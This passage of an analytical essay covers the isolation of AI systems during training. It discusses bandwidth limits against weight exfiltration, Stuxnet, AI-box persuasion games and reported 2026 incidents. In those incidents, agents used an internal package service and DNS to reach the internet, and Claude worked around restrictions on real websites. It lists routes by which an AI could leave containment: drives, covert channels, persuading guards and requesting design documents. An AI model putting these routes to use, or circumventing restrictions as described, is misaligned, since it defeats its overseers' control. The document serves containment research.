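Sending 54 billion bytes (432 billion bits) at 1 million bits per second takes 432,000 seconds, or five days. That gives the staff plenty of time to notice the steady traffic and pull the cable. Nobody could react to a transfer that takes less than a second.

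The developer would have to lower the limit to about 1.9 bits per second for the written description to take five days as well. A person typing 40 words a minute produces more than ten times as many bits per second. A speed limit that protects the weights therefore does very little to stop design facts from getting in or out.

Some improvements are as easy to send as facts. For example, the instructions for Fan and colleagues' best edit fit in a sentence. Qwen's weights are public, so anyone outside who received that sentence could download the model and make the same change.

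The limit also has to allow legitimate work. A model writing 50 tokens a second to one user sends roughly 1,600 bits a second, so one megabit per second is enough for about 600 conversations at once. That would be plenty for a research team but too little for a public chatbot. The limit also applies only to data sent over the cable. Someone could copy all 54 gigabytes to a memory card the size of a fingernail and carry it out of the building in a minute.

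### Stuxnet

The best-known program to cross an air gap is Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010. It damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz, where the control computers weren't connected to the internet. Turchin cites it as an example of how data can cross an air gap on a flash drive.

Stuxnet's makers couldn't count on sending it orders once it was inside the plant, so they built in everything it needed, including detailed knowledge of the plant's equipment. While the centrifuges were breaking, the worm showed the operators normal readings. Babcock and colleagues had this kind of tampering in mind when they said an air gap doesn't protect monitoring. Stuxnet also spread to many thousands of computers outside Iran.

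The comparison with AI is imperfect, because Stuxnet's makers were outside and wanted to get in. An AI system would start inside, but to get out, it would need someone to carry out a drive and plug it in elsewhere, and its weights would be far larger than a worm. Its developer could also search people at the door, which is easier when only a few work there.

Researchers have shown that disconnected computers can leak data in other ways too, including through radio waves, sound, heat and light.

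### Isolation at AI companies in 2026

*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), an account of the changes OpenAI made after the Hugging Face break-in, explains how the agents had escaped their isolation. OpenAI ran an internal service from which its research computers fetched software packages. The agents wrote files to that service and used it as a message board, then reached the internet through it.

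OpenAI responded by removing potentially vulnerable shared services and separating its riskier work from the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the new controls are meant to hold even if an intruder breaks into one service. In October 2026 the company went further, saying its most advanced models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, 2026).

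According to *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026), the models use a stored copy of the web instead. Turchin suggested this in 2021, pointing out that a live connection can't really be read-only because every page request sends something out. A stored copy solves that problem, but the model can still learn about its design from the papers, manuals and public code in the copy, unless someone has removed them.

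OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes how the company currently contains models in training. According to 日本時事新聞's summary, three barriers surround each model: a sandbox, a virtual machine (a simulated computer that separates the model from the real one), and a boundary between the whole cluster and the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models repeatedly try to get through these barriers. The monitoring system alerts security staff and automatically stops the job if it detects that a model has reached the internet.

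OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that staff can also use to stop jobs. It halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and it is designed to stop the output if the system itself breaks down. At one megabit per second, 4.4 megabytes could be sent in 35 seconds. That is less than 0.01% of a 54-gigabyte model, but more than 40 copies of a 100-kilobyte design description.

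Deciding to halt a system can take much longer than halting it. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent training on a search task used DNS, the internet's directory of addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. DNS lookups can carry short messages, and OpenAI had left a gap in its DNS configuration. Monitoring detected the activity within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the job took another two and a half hours. At one megabit per second, that would be enough time to move about 2% of the weights. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and blocked the route in two independent places.

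In a similar change, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Its report *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) says that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the harm to be minimal.

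Both companies were mainly protecting other people's computers from their models. Neither seems to have been trying to keep the models from learning about themselves, and OpenAI's next stage makes this fairly clear. Once a model passes the tests for use by staff, it leaves the isolated environment, can reach the internet and the company's internal messages, and gets its widest access to the company's source code. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk and from then on relies more on monitoring and on the model's own good behaviour.

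No published standard appears to cover how to isolate a data centre from the AI inside it. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* comes closest, but it builds on RAND's scale of human attackers. Defences against outside attackers need to be strongest at the perimeter, but a model starts inside it, next to the protected files.

### Updates, usefulness and people

An isolated system still needs software updates, and each one is an opportunity for something else to cross the air gap. Frequent updates become routine, so people check them less carefully, while infrequent updates leave the barriers inside the machine with publicly known flaws. The air gap helps a little here because the system can't read about flaws discovered after its training, but a model that is good at finding flaws could find them itself.

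Isolation also takes money and time. OpenAI says that meeting its new standards was very expensive and delayed its research, and that many jobs stayed paused until engineers had moved them to safer environments. It estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as producing the model output being monitored. Babcock and colleagues warned in 2016 that developers may connect an isolated machine to something to get past a technical problem. Developers are therefore likely to weaken isolation that makes their everyday work miserable.

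An AI without internet access can still be useful, although Turchin says it would not be. Mathematics needs very little from outside, and OpenAI's examples of research use include a team of 10,000 agents working on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stored copy of the web is enough for many other tasks. But an isolated system can't answer the public, book a flight or fix a customer's server, so it can't do most of what companies sell agents for. Isolation is probably most useful for testing a model that nobody trusts yet. Babcock and colleagues point out, however, that the tests needed to show whether a model is safe to test may themselves be dangerous.

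However well the hardware is isolated, an AI system could still get out by persuading the people who deal with it. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* describes role-plays in which Eliezer Yudkowsky played a boxed AI and another person played its guard. The guard would get $10 for refusing to let the AI out, but Yudkowsky persuaded the guard to release him in three of five games. Five games between volunteers are weak evidence about trained staff with more at stake, but they show that a person can sometimes talk a guard into releasing the AI, and a more persuasive system might succeed more often.

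Only a few people need to talk to an isolated AI, and Babcock and colleagues thought this would help because a developer can select and train them carefully. Turchin would also require a group to agree before anyone let the AI out. These precautions are better suited to a request for release than to a routine request for information. A request for an error log or a hardware manual to fix a fault may be legitimate, and an engineer who fulfills it gives the system information about its design without breaking any rule.

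The system's output also has to leave the isolated hardware to be useful. If an isolated model writes serving code and engineers install it on connected machines, they have moved a program written by the model across the air gap. They would need to check it as carefully as software from an untrusted source, and the more useful the model is, the more of its code they will have to read.
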